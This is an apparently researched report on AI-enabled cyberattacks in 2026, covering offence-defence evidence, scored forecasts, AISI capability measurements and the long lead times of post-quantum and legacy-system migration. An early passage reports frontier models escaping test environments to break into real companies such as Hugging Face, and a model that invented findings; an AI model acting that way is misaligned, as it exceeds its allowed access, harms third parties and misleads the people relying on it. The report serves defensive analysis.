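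Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones, and the model exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that attacks so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. The campaign is better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it makes them more skilled. One group could try 30 organisations with labour that would once have covered a few.

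The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that evidence of AI use in real attacks has grown since the year before. The evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses. These companies can see what customers do on their services, but not what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real companies without a human attacker. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw, and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Bloomberg reported that this took hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks.

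Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September, and Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

Many reports described OpenAI's models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this description shifts responsibility away from the people who removed the safeguards and failed to seal off the test. The models were following the company's instruction to find a way through computer systems, and nobody had enforced a boundary. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this a failure of containment, and any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model.

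These incidents still bear on the offence-defence balance. AISI's simulated networks had no security team watching, while Hugging Face was a working company with technical staff. The models also used a previously unknown flaw in the Hugging Face case, which weakens the claim that AI only exploits neglected basics. But the public learns only about tests that ended in a break-in, and nobody has published how often models reached a real company's network and failed to get in. The incidents therefore show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

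### Did criminals already have enough easy targets?

Sceptics think the alarm is out of proportion to the harm shown in the figures above. "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets," Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Bloomberg in July. At that point CISA's list of exploited flaws had grown no faster than in earlier years. That month Garrity also called the impact of AI real but modest.

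This has a good economic explanation. Criminals already had more open targets than they could rob, and if the supply of go-betweens limits how much they can steal, as Herley argues, a better way to break in helps them little.

That argument applies to thieves who pick whichever victim is easiest, but not to a spy or saboteur who wants to attack one particular ministry or power company. It is also weaker for ransomware gangs, who demand payment from the victim and don't need to empty an account. Cheaper attacks make more victims worth targeting for them.

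Attackers also lacked the best tools for most of 2026, because the labs restricted access to them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the strongest models that anyone could download. In a July test by the British and American governments, it failed to build a full exploit for any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models succeeded on about 20. But it did take over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. A low number of attacks while attackers lacked the strongest models is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when they have them.

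Reported attacks are a poor measure of attackers' gains. A victim who finds an intruder can seldom tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. Companies that never find the intruder report nothing, and spies take care to stay hidden. Lists of exploited flaws count a flaw once whether attackers used it on one server or a million. The lists also vary with who compiles them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 flaws, only 12 of which had reached CISA's list. Evidence often surfaces months after an attack, so even a sharp rise would take time to appear.

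A sceptic can fairly reply that a rise in harm nobody can detect is unproven. The FBI's figures for 2025 don't settle the point, because they cover the year before Mythos. Nobody can say how much AI has increased losses from break-ins until comparable figures for 2026 appear. The evidence is stronger on what attackers could now do and on how slowly many defenders fix security flaws.

That slowness is concentrated in what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old systems and few staff. They contrast these with firms whose business depends on good security, which will pay for the best defence available. Better models let these firms fix flaws that had survived for decades. Trailing-edge organisations face attackers with the same models but often cannot apply last month's fixes, let alone use AI to find their own flaws. They include water companies and local hospitals,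 so their customers can't easily avoid them.

Defenders can also lose access to the models. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after the US government restricted their export. Defenders in allied countries lost access without warning, while attackers running downloaded models were unaffected.

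## How soon did leaders say it would happen, and were they right?

Defenders keep their head start only until attackers get models as good as the ones the labs restrict. Leaders of AI companies and security agencies have repeatedly predicted when that will happen, and some of those predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### Forecasts made before Mythos

Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 about technology that looked plausible within five years, or by 2023. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, gave a US Senate subcommittee a shorter horizon. The Center for AI Policy, in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, quotes him as saying that the systems expected in "two to three years" carried a substantial risk of filling in "all the missing pieces" for many more people who wanted to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

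That forecast was about biology, but *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) also listed cybersecurity among the fields in which people could misuse AI on a grand scale. The timing was good for cybersecurity, since Mythos Preview appeared two years and eight months later. The biology forecast is harder to judge. OpenAI rated a model High for biological risk in July 2025, but only as a precaution. No AI-enabled attack of the size Amodei described is publicly known, and a forecast of "substantial risk" could be right whether or not one happens.

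Britain's NCSC uses fixed terms for probability, which makes its forecasts easier to check. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. In May 2025, looking to 2027 and beyond, it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable if defences did not keep up. Paul Chichester, its director of operations, gave a timeframe of two or three years for this, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. According to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, the NCSC also judged in May 2025 that AI would bring more intrusions rather than new kinds of attack, and that a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack was unlikely before 2027.

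### The warnings of 2026

In April 2026 Logan Graham urged people to prepare for a world in which abilities like those of Mythos are broadly available "in 6, 12, 24 months". The Decoder also quotes him as saying that within a year Mythos "will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. By July, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of that class within six to 12 months.

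On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026).

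More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on 27 August, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported. In the letter, which appears in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. They wrote of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, which Axios reported more firmly as organisations having only months to prepare.

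The most alarming forecast came from a small conference in mid-October. Mowshowitz reports that many people there expected AI to make the internet severely hostile within six to 12 months. Some worried that people would have to assume an attacker controlled any phone connected to it. Several recommended preparing at home for interruptions to power, water and supplies. After the PHP flaw became public a few days later, Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, compared the moment to 1 March 2020 and asked whether internet lockdowns might follow in a couple of months. Mowshowitz advised taking basic precautions without panicking.

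In its annual review in November, the NCSC judged that British infrastructure was likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably from hostile states, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. In December, Peter Haigh forecast that open models would match Astra during 2027.

Sceptics have mostly argued about what attackers have done so far and have rarely given dates. The closest thing to a dated forecast of calm was FIRST's June estimate of how many flaws would be recorded in 2026, which had proved far too low by November.

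### How the forecasts have fared

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Horizon ends | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | AI tools that imitate voices, find flaws and write exploits | 2023 | Right on voices, about three years early on exploits |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI enables many more people to mount large biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Unsettled |
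| NCSC, January 2024 | More cyberattacks, with greater impact | January 2026 | Probably right, but AI's share is unknown |
| NCSC, May 2025 | More intrusions, not new kinds of attack | 2027 | Right so far |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attack "unlikely" | End of 2026 | Arguably happened in July 2026 |
| Altman, July 2025 | A fraud crisis driven by AI | "Very, very soon" | Too vague to score |
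| AISI, November 2025 | Length of cyber tasks that models complete doubles every eight months | None | Too slow by February 2026 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | New models may rate High in cybersecurity | None | Right by February 2026 |
| Graham, April 2026 | Abilities like those of Mythos become broadly available | October 2026, April 2027 or April 2028 | Depends on the meaning of "available" |
| Graham, May 2026 | Mythos looks "quite dumb" beside newer models | May 2027 | Right by September 2026 |
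| AISI, 2026 | No model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | End of 2026 | Wrong, because two did |
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | AI transforms attack and defence | "Months" | Too vague to score |
| Open letter, August 2026 | Far more widespread and sophisticated AI-enabled attacks | "Coming months" | Too vague to score |
| Conference, October 2026 | A severely hostile internet | April to October 2027 | Not yet due |
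| NCSC, November 2026 | Repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure | Late 2028 | Not yet due |
| Haigh, December 2026 | Open models match Astra's hacking ability | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The row on the NCSC's "unlikely" judgement is the most debatable. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had no human attacker, so on a broad reading it was a fully automated advanced attack. But the NCSC was assessing threats from hostile people, and no criminal or spy is publicly known to have run such an attack from start to finish. Also, "unlikely" on the British government's scale means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so one such attack does not show that the estimate was bad.

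The NCSC's other 2025 judgement has held up better. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, none of the AI use that the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. It is harder to credit AI with fulfilling the NCSC's 2024 forecast. City AM reported that nationally significant attacks had more than doubled in the year to May 2025, but much of the increase may have been ordinary ransomware.

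The August letter could have included a checkable prediction, such as that attackers would begin using at least 150 new flaws a month by August 2027, about twice VulnCheck's 2025 average. VulnCheck's counts from July to mid-November already exceed that figure, if they are comparable with earlier ones. But this prediction would have tested only how active attackers were, not how much they relied on AI. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, went further in October and called a major attack on the country "likely, if not inevitable". He gave no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong.

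### What the short horizons rest on

Much of the official urgency in 2026 comes from AISI's measurements of how long a task a model can complete unaided. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* shows how these measurements reached company boards. Ministers wrote to business leaders in April, and techUK said as background that AI capabilities were now doubling every four months.

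AISI measures something narrower, the length of hacking task that a model can complete. Its staff assign each exercise in a set a length, the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and used expert guesses for the rest. Each model then attempts every exercise with a budget of 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. From the results, AISI estimates the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time.

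The slope of the curve gives a doubling time, and small differences in it make a large difference to yearly growth. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year.

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings. That would have taken until about the end of 2028 at eight months per doubling, or until about August 2027 at 4.7 months. But Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so this comparison somewhat overstates how surprising the result was. Starting from 32 minutes would remove only one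 doubling, though, and both projected dates would still have been much too late.

These figures are less precise than they look. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but the long end of the scale relies on six tasks with few human timings. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can tell that Mythos exceeded the trend but not by how much. The token budget also biases the results downwards. AISI found that larger budgets raise the estimated horizon, and without the cap the latest models succeed too often to calculate one.

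Other researchers had estimated shorter doubling times earlier. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a study from mid-2025, gave about five months, though its author estimated the human times rather than measuring them. Lyptus Research, a safety group that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures software engineering ability, imply 4.2 months. All these estimates follow METR's general approach, so they could share its faults, but AISI's eight months looks like the outlier. AISI published that figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and its staff halved it two months later.

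techUK's phrase "capabilities are doubling" also suggests more than AISI measured. A model that completes tasks twice as long does not necessarily break into twice as many companies. AISI called its curve neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and said it could not tell when models would reach a given ability or how they would fare against defended systems.

### Three meanings of "broadly available"

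Graham's forecast could mean that another lab has a model as good as Mythos Preview, that the public can buy one, or that anyone can download one. These differences matter a lot to defenders, because only a downloadable model is beyond its developer's control.

OpenAI caught up with Mythos almost at once on some tests. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, from gentic news, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos 68.6%. AISI had scored Mythos itself at 73% in April, so a gap of three points means little. Mythos kept a clear lead in building exploits until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overtook it on ExploitBench around the start of July. OpenAI therefore took between one and three months to catch up, depending on the skill. Anthropic's later forecast that "many" companies would catch up has less support. SC Media lists a Chinese system that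 its maker's founder called "China's version of Mythos" and a Japanese one that its developer ranked beside Mythos, but companies' claims about their own products are weak evidence.

The public could buy a stronger model within five months. OpenAI gave only vetted users access to GPT-5.6's most advanced cyber functions, but in September it announced that GPT-6 Astra would go to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. That is a month sooner than Graham's shortest estimate if a model that refuses most hacking requests counts as available, though for an attacker who can't get past the refusals, it doesn't.

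By early December, eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, no open-weight model had clearly matched it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on short exercises, but only as well as one nearly seven months old on simulated network attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best American models.

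Epoch AI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in general ability. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

| Source | Period | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
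| Lyptus Research | April 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber exercises | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Up to 7 months |
| Barry | November 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

Six or seven months before November is April or May, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, so a difference of a few weeks in the lag changes whether GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos or with its much weaker predecessors. A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability, which depends on how fast models improve. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model six months behind can, or about 2.4 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months.

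The lag may be longer for building exploits. In July Drew Dennison of Semgrep, a company that makes code-checking tools, told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at that skill. Kimi K3 built no full browser exploit in the joint test reported that month in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which supports his claim.

But an open model can be useful to attackers before it matches Mythos. Semgrep tested how well models find a common website mistake that lets a visitor open another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Anthropic's coding agent and cost about 17 cents for each mistake it found. Dennison said that good software that directs a model to the right parts of a program made more difference than the choice of model.

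Haigh's forecast for 2027 is cautious by comparison. Help Net Security reports that he assumed a lag of four to six months, which would put an open equivalent of September's Astra between January and March. Barry's figure would put it in March or April. Haigh allowed the whole year, in case open developers are slow to repeat the jumps of 2026.

### Who tends to be early, and who late

Since 2023, forecasts of what models could do have mostly been right or too slow. AISI's record is the clearest example. It revised its doubling time once, saw two models beat the new figure within about two months, and then saw models compromise its Zero Energy range sooner than it had expected. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reports. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*, a Romanian account,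 adds that AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them. Forecasts extrapolated from past models lag whenever progress speeds up, and AISI had little reason to exaggerate the strength of its own test.

Forecasts of harm have a weaker record, mainly because few forecasters specify what would count as harm. Incentives probably matter most in these forecasts. Officials take more blame for a threat they missed than for one that never came, so they have good reason to warn early and avoid numbers. The companies behind the August letter asked governments to fund cyber defence and widen access to capable models, and several of them sell those things. Closed labs also gain if lawmakers come to fear open models.

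The labs have an advantage over outsiders because they can see their own next models. When OpenAI predicted in December 2025 that a model might soon rate High, it was partly describing its own work in progress, and the model arrived two months later. Anthropic's prediction that rivals would soon catch up is also more believable because it was commercially awkward, since customers value a six-month lead less than one of several years.

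Among the sceptics, Dustin Childs works for Trend Micro, which sells protection, so his doubts in July about the "doom and gloom prophets" ran against his employer's commercial interest and deserve some weight. VulnCheck's position is more mixed, because it tells customers which few flaws attackers use and so does well if most flaws don't matter. People presumably attended the October conference partly because they were worried, so their agreement is weak evidence.

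People also remember the warnings that came true better than those that didn't. A fair count would include OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 and the five-year horizon of 2018, which was too short for the most important prediction.

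## Why might preparation take years?

A forecast of when an attack will become possible is most useful alongside an estimate of how long protection will take. If a bank needs eight years to replace its encryption and attackers will be able to break the existing encryption in seven, the bank is already a year late. Anthropic made this argument more broadly when it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, writing that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while frontier models were likely to advance substantially within months.

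Lead time is the time between deciding to protect something and completing the protection. A defender who starts today is safe if the lead time is shorter than the time until the threat arrives. A defender who waits for proof can start only once the threat is real, and is then exposed for the whole lead time. That hardly matters for a phone app that updates overnight, but it matters a lot for equipment that takes ten years to replace.

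By itself, this argument would justify starting work immediately on almost any imaginable danger that is slow to remedy. A defender also has to consider how likely the threat is and how much starting early would cost.

### Mosca's inequality

Secrets make the problem worse, because an attacker can record an encrypted message now and read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this into an inequality that people who plan encryption still use. There is trouble if

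time the secrets must last + time to migrate > time until the threat arrives.

The inequality in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) holds for any way of breaking encryption, not only quantum computers.

For example, an insurer might have to keep customer files secret for 10 years and need 8 years to change its encryption, while attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 9. Files encrypted just before the change is complete must stay secret until year 18, but attackers who have copied them could read them from year 9. The table shows how this 9-year gap arises.

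| Insurer sends the file in | File must stay secret until | Years in which an attacker could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 (today) | Year 10 | 1 |
| Year 4 | Year 14 | 5 |
| Year 8, just before migration ends | Year 18 | 9 |

Even a file sent today is exposed for a year. An overnight migration would protect everything the insurer sends from tomorrow, but not files that someone has already copied. To avoid any exposure, the insurer would have had to finish migrating a year ago. Shortening the migration from 8 years to 3 would still reduce the longest exposure from 9 years to 4 and leave far fewer files exposed.

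Nobody knows how long it will be until the threat arrives. In 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. Nobody is publicly known to have done it, which was the more likely outcome under his estimate. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and some others think a capable quantum computer could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. A medical record that must stay private for 20 years fails the inequality on nearly all of these dates, however fast the hospital migrates. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found but have not published could bring the date forward, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

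For digital signatures and physical equipment, the first term drops out. A forged signature does harm only when a device accepts it, so the device is safe if its owner replaces it before forgery becomes possible. Suppose a water company has 400 pump controllers that accept software updates signed with an old algorithm. Its engineers can replace 50 a year, so replacing them all takes eight years. If forgery becomes possible after five years, 150 of the old controllers are still in service, and the last one stays exposed for three more years. The company could have avoided this by starting three years earlier or, if it could find the engineers, by replacing 80 a year.

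### The move to post-quantum encryption

The largest preparation of this kind began in December 2016, when NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, although no quantum computer was close to breaking either. NIST accepted 69 proposals for study and published the first three standards in August 2024, so choosing and standardizing the algorithms alone took more than seven and a half years.

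Installing post-quantum algorithms should take longer. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) wrote for NIST in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that moving from a new standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Companies must build the algorithm into products, customers must buy the products, and technicians must fit them into existing systems. Counting from August 2024, when NIST published its first post-quantum standards, the transition would finish between 2034 and 2044.

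Most official deadlines are at or before the early end of that range. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* is the source for Australia's deadline, and Coker (2026), *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, is the source for the technology companies'.

| Who | What is due | When |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft | Full migration of their own systems | 2029 |
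| Australia | Complete transition | 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most sensitive systems | Post-quantum methods for agreeing keys | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most sensitive systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| Britain | A plan, then the most urgent migrations, then everything | 2028, 2031, 2035 |
| Systems that follow NIST's standards | Old algorithms discouraged, then banned | After 2030, after 2035 |

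The two American federal deadlines come from an executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). In its final transition report, published in October, NIST says they "leave little margin", as Coker reports. Agencies need machine-readable lists of the encryption in each product to find old algorithms automatically, but the order gives officials until March 2027 to say what those lists should contain. It gives NIST until the end of 2027 to complete a trial migration of some of its own systems. Agencies that wait for the lessons from that trial will have three years left to change how their most sensitive systems agree keys. The order also makes the work subject to available funds.

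The AI discoveries have made the transition more urgent but have not yet led to new dates. On 3 December NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and said it needed to reconsider how long the old algorithms would remain adequate. It will publish a faster timetable for retiring them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Britain kept its existing dates. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to concentrate on the 2031 milestone and recommended a "measured approach" for most other users.

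One part of the migration has gone quickly. Cloudflare says 73% of the human traffic through its network already has post-quantum protection, according to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. A few companies make most browsers and update them automatically, so a change by those companies and Cloudflare covers millions of people who don't have to do anything. The historical range of 10 to 20 years therefore applies mainly to equipment and private systems that nobody can update remotely, and much less to software that a few firms control.

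### Where the time goes

An organisation has to find its encryption before it can replace it. A hospital may use RSA in its website, its door locks, its backup software and a scanner whose maker closed years ago, and no single person is likely to know about all four. Some of the work then has to happen in a fixed order. As Moody and colleagues explain, an application often can't change until other people have updated the communication rules it follows, the code library it calls, the hardware that stores its keys and the system that issues its certificates.

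Replacing signatures is especially slow because the protection arrives only when every checker has stopped accepting the old kind. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of root certificates, which identify the few authorities that a browser or device trusts to vouch for everyone else. Adding a new post-quantum root prepares devices for the change, but an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can still deceive every device that trusts it, including those that also trust the new one. No one can safely remove the old root until website owners, software makers and certificate issuers have all moved to the new one.

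The new algorithms also have larger keys and signatures. According to Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, the smallest version of ML-DSA has a public key of 1,312 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic curve. Its signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA. The difference hardly matters on a laptop, but a cheap sensor may not have enough memory.

Sometimes the old algorithm is built into a chip. Many devices check a signature each time they start, so that they run only the maker's software. The part that does the checking is deliberately hard to change, to keep attackers from altering it. The NSA warned on 2 December that buying such equipment without post-quantum protection could "require costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Hurst suggests that buyers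 ask a supplier how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify its software. An answer such as "you'd have to replace the board" is useful while the buyer can still choose another product.

Government users need certified encryption modules, and laboratories and officials must examine each one. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the certification queue would be in much better shape if the agency had not recently lost staff. The June order directed NIST to speed up the process. Writing rules also takes time. NIST published a draft of its transition report in November 2024, took comments until January 2025 and issued the final version in October 2026.

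Work can take even longer when no one person is responsible for it. US federal sites were due to have DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets a computer check that a web address leads where it should, by December 2009. Agencies had guidance, a trial system to practise on and a deadline for submitting their plans. Nearly 17 years later, Hurst notes, NIST's public scans still find unsigned federal addresses. The June order is meant to avoid a repeat by requiring every agency to name one person to lead its post-quantum migration.

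### Machines that run for decades

According to NIST's guide to securing industrial equipment, office computers last three to five years, while the controllers that run pumps, turbines and production lines last 10 to 15. Many controllers stay in use longer. A controller bought in December 2026 with a 15-year life will still be running in 2041, six years after NIST bans the old algorithms in systems that follow its standards.

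Even when a fix exists, an operator may have to wait years for a chance to install it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that much security research assumes a controlled test environment, whereas infrastructure operators face continuous operation, short testing windows and a mixture of old and new equipment. If a refinery shuts down for maintenance every four years, a fix that needs a shutdown will wait two years on average, and four more if it fails its test. Thapa and colleagues also describe a power grid whose recovery from a failure stalls because nobody is sure whether the operator or its supplier is responsible.

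Medical devices have a similar problem. The FBI told hospitals in 2022 that device hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, although makers may support the software for much less time. Since 2023, US law has required makers who seek approval for a new connected device to show how they will fix its security flaws. The law does not cover most of the machines that hospitals already own, so hospitals will benefit from it only as they buy new scanners and infusion pumps.

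Banks seldom replace their software, even though they could do so without moving any machinery. Many still run account systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the programs work and few current employees understand everything they do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia took about five years and more than A$1 billion to replace its core system. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform over one weekend in April 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. The failure cost TSB about £330 million, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. A careful bank therefore has good reason to take years over such a change, even as attackers get faster.

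### Rewriting the riskiest code

Another slow remedy is to move software to programming languages that prevent common flaws. Programs written in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for them, and attackers often use such mistakes to take control. Microsoft has said that these mistakes account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes each year. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of them automatically. Operating systems and browsers contain tens of millions of lines of C and C++. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason their search with Mythos concentrated on memory mistakes.

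Google left most of Android's old code alone and wrote new code in memory-safe languages, which was quicker than rewriting everything. The share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This worked because most flaws are in recent code, as older ones are gradually found and fixed. Even so, it took five years at a company with excellent engineers and full control of its code. The US government asked other software makers only to publish a plan for memory safety by the start of 2026, and set no date for finishing the work.

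Models like Mythos complicate Google's shortcut. If a model can find flaws that have survived for 27 years, old code is more dangerous than its record suggests, at least until its maker has searched it with an equally good model. Rewriting code in a memory-safe language doesn't remove every memory flaw either. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found one in a program that was written in such a language and keeps cloud customers' machines separate. The flaw was in code that had to handle raw memory directly to communicate with the hardware.

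### SHA-3, a replacement for something that still worked

Cryptographers have prepared early in the past. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and digital signatures depend on nobody being able to make two files with the same fingerprint. In 2004 and 2005, a team led by the mathematician Xiaoyun Wang broke the widely used hash function MD5 and showed that another, SHA-1, was weaker than it should be. The newer SHA-2 family had a similar design, and cryptographers worried that the attacks might be extended to it.

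Nobody had broken SHA-2 when NIST opened a competition for an alternative in November 2007. NIST received 64 entries, chose a winner with a very different design from SHA-2 in 2012, and published it as the SHA-3 standard in August 2015. The feared attack on SHA-2 has never appeared in public, and most systems still use it. In hindsight NIST could have waited, but starting early wasted little effort because NIST never told anyone to abandon SHA-2. The work also proved useful for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which both use functions from the SHA-3 standard.

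SHA-1 shows how long a replacement can take even when a usable successor already exists. Researchers knew of its weakness in 2005 and produced the first pair of different files with the same fingerprint in 2017. Browsers stopped trusting websites that relied on it at around the same time, but other uses continued. NIST plans to end those by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning.

### Was the year 2000 effort necessary?

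Many programs written before the 1990s stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Unlike almost every other threat in computer security, this one had a known date. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, began fixing its systems in 1989 and announced at the end of 1998 that it was ready. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

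Very little went wrong with computers when the year 2000 arrived, and people still disagree about why. Sceptics note that Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. Many small businesses and schools did almost nothing and also had little trouble. Sceptics argue that these places would have suffered if the danger had been as great as consultants claimed.

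Defenders of the effort reply that late starters relied less on computers and received repaired software from the same international suppliers. They can also point to errors that got through. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. If similar errors had appeared in pension or payment systems all in the same week, they would have been hard to repair quickly.

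The sceptics are probably right that much of the money went on systems that could have waited until they failed. Their evidence is weaker for large, old financial systems, because few countries left those unrepaired. It also applies poorly to attacks. A program that misread the date in January 2000 failed by accident, and its owner usually noticed. Attackers choose their targets, look for systems that nobody has repaired, and try not to be noticed, so waiting for a failure is a bad way to deal with them.

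### Does AI shorten preparation too?

If AI makes attacks arrive sooner, it may also help defenders finish preparing sooner. Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements made Mythos better at both exploiting and fixing flaws. In DARPA's 2025 contest, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43, taking about 45 minutes on average. More recently, Claude wrote fixes for the Internet Archive during the PHP emergency.

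Changing large amounts of old code has also become faster. Amazon's chief executive said in 2024 that an AI tool had cut the work of upgrading a typical application to a newer version of Java from 50 developer-days to a few hours. Google engineers reported in 2025 that a model had written about three-quarters of the code changes in 39 migrations, which the developers estimated had halved the total time. The remaining time went on work such as reviewing, testing and releasing the changes. Both companies sell such tools, but their figures predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they probably understate how fast code can now be rewritten.

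Machine-checked proofs could change more. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools, which few companies could afford. Biometric Update reports that AI models have since written machine-checkable proofs of Anthropic's lattice results. Proving ordinary programs correct may therefore soon become affordable. But a proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification for a door lock omits the requirement that a dismissed employee's card stop working, a lock proven to meet it can still open for that card.

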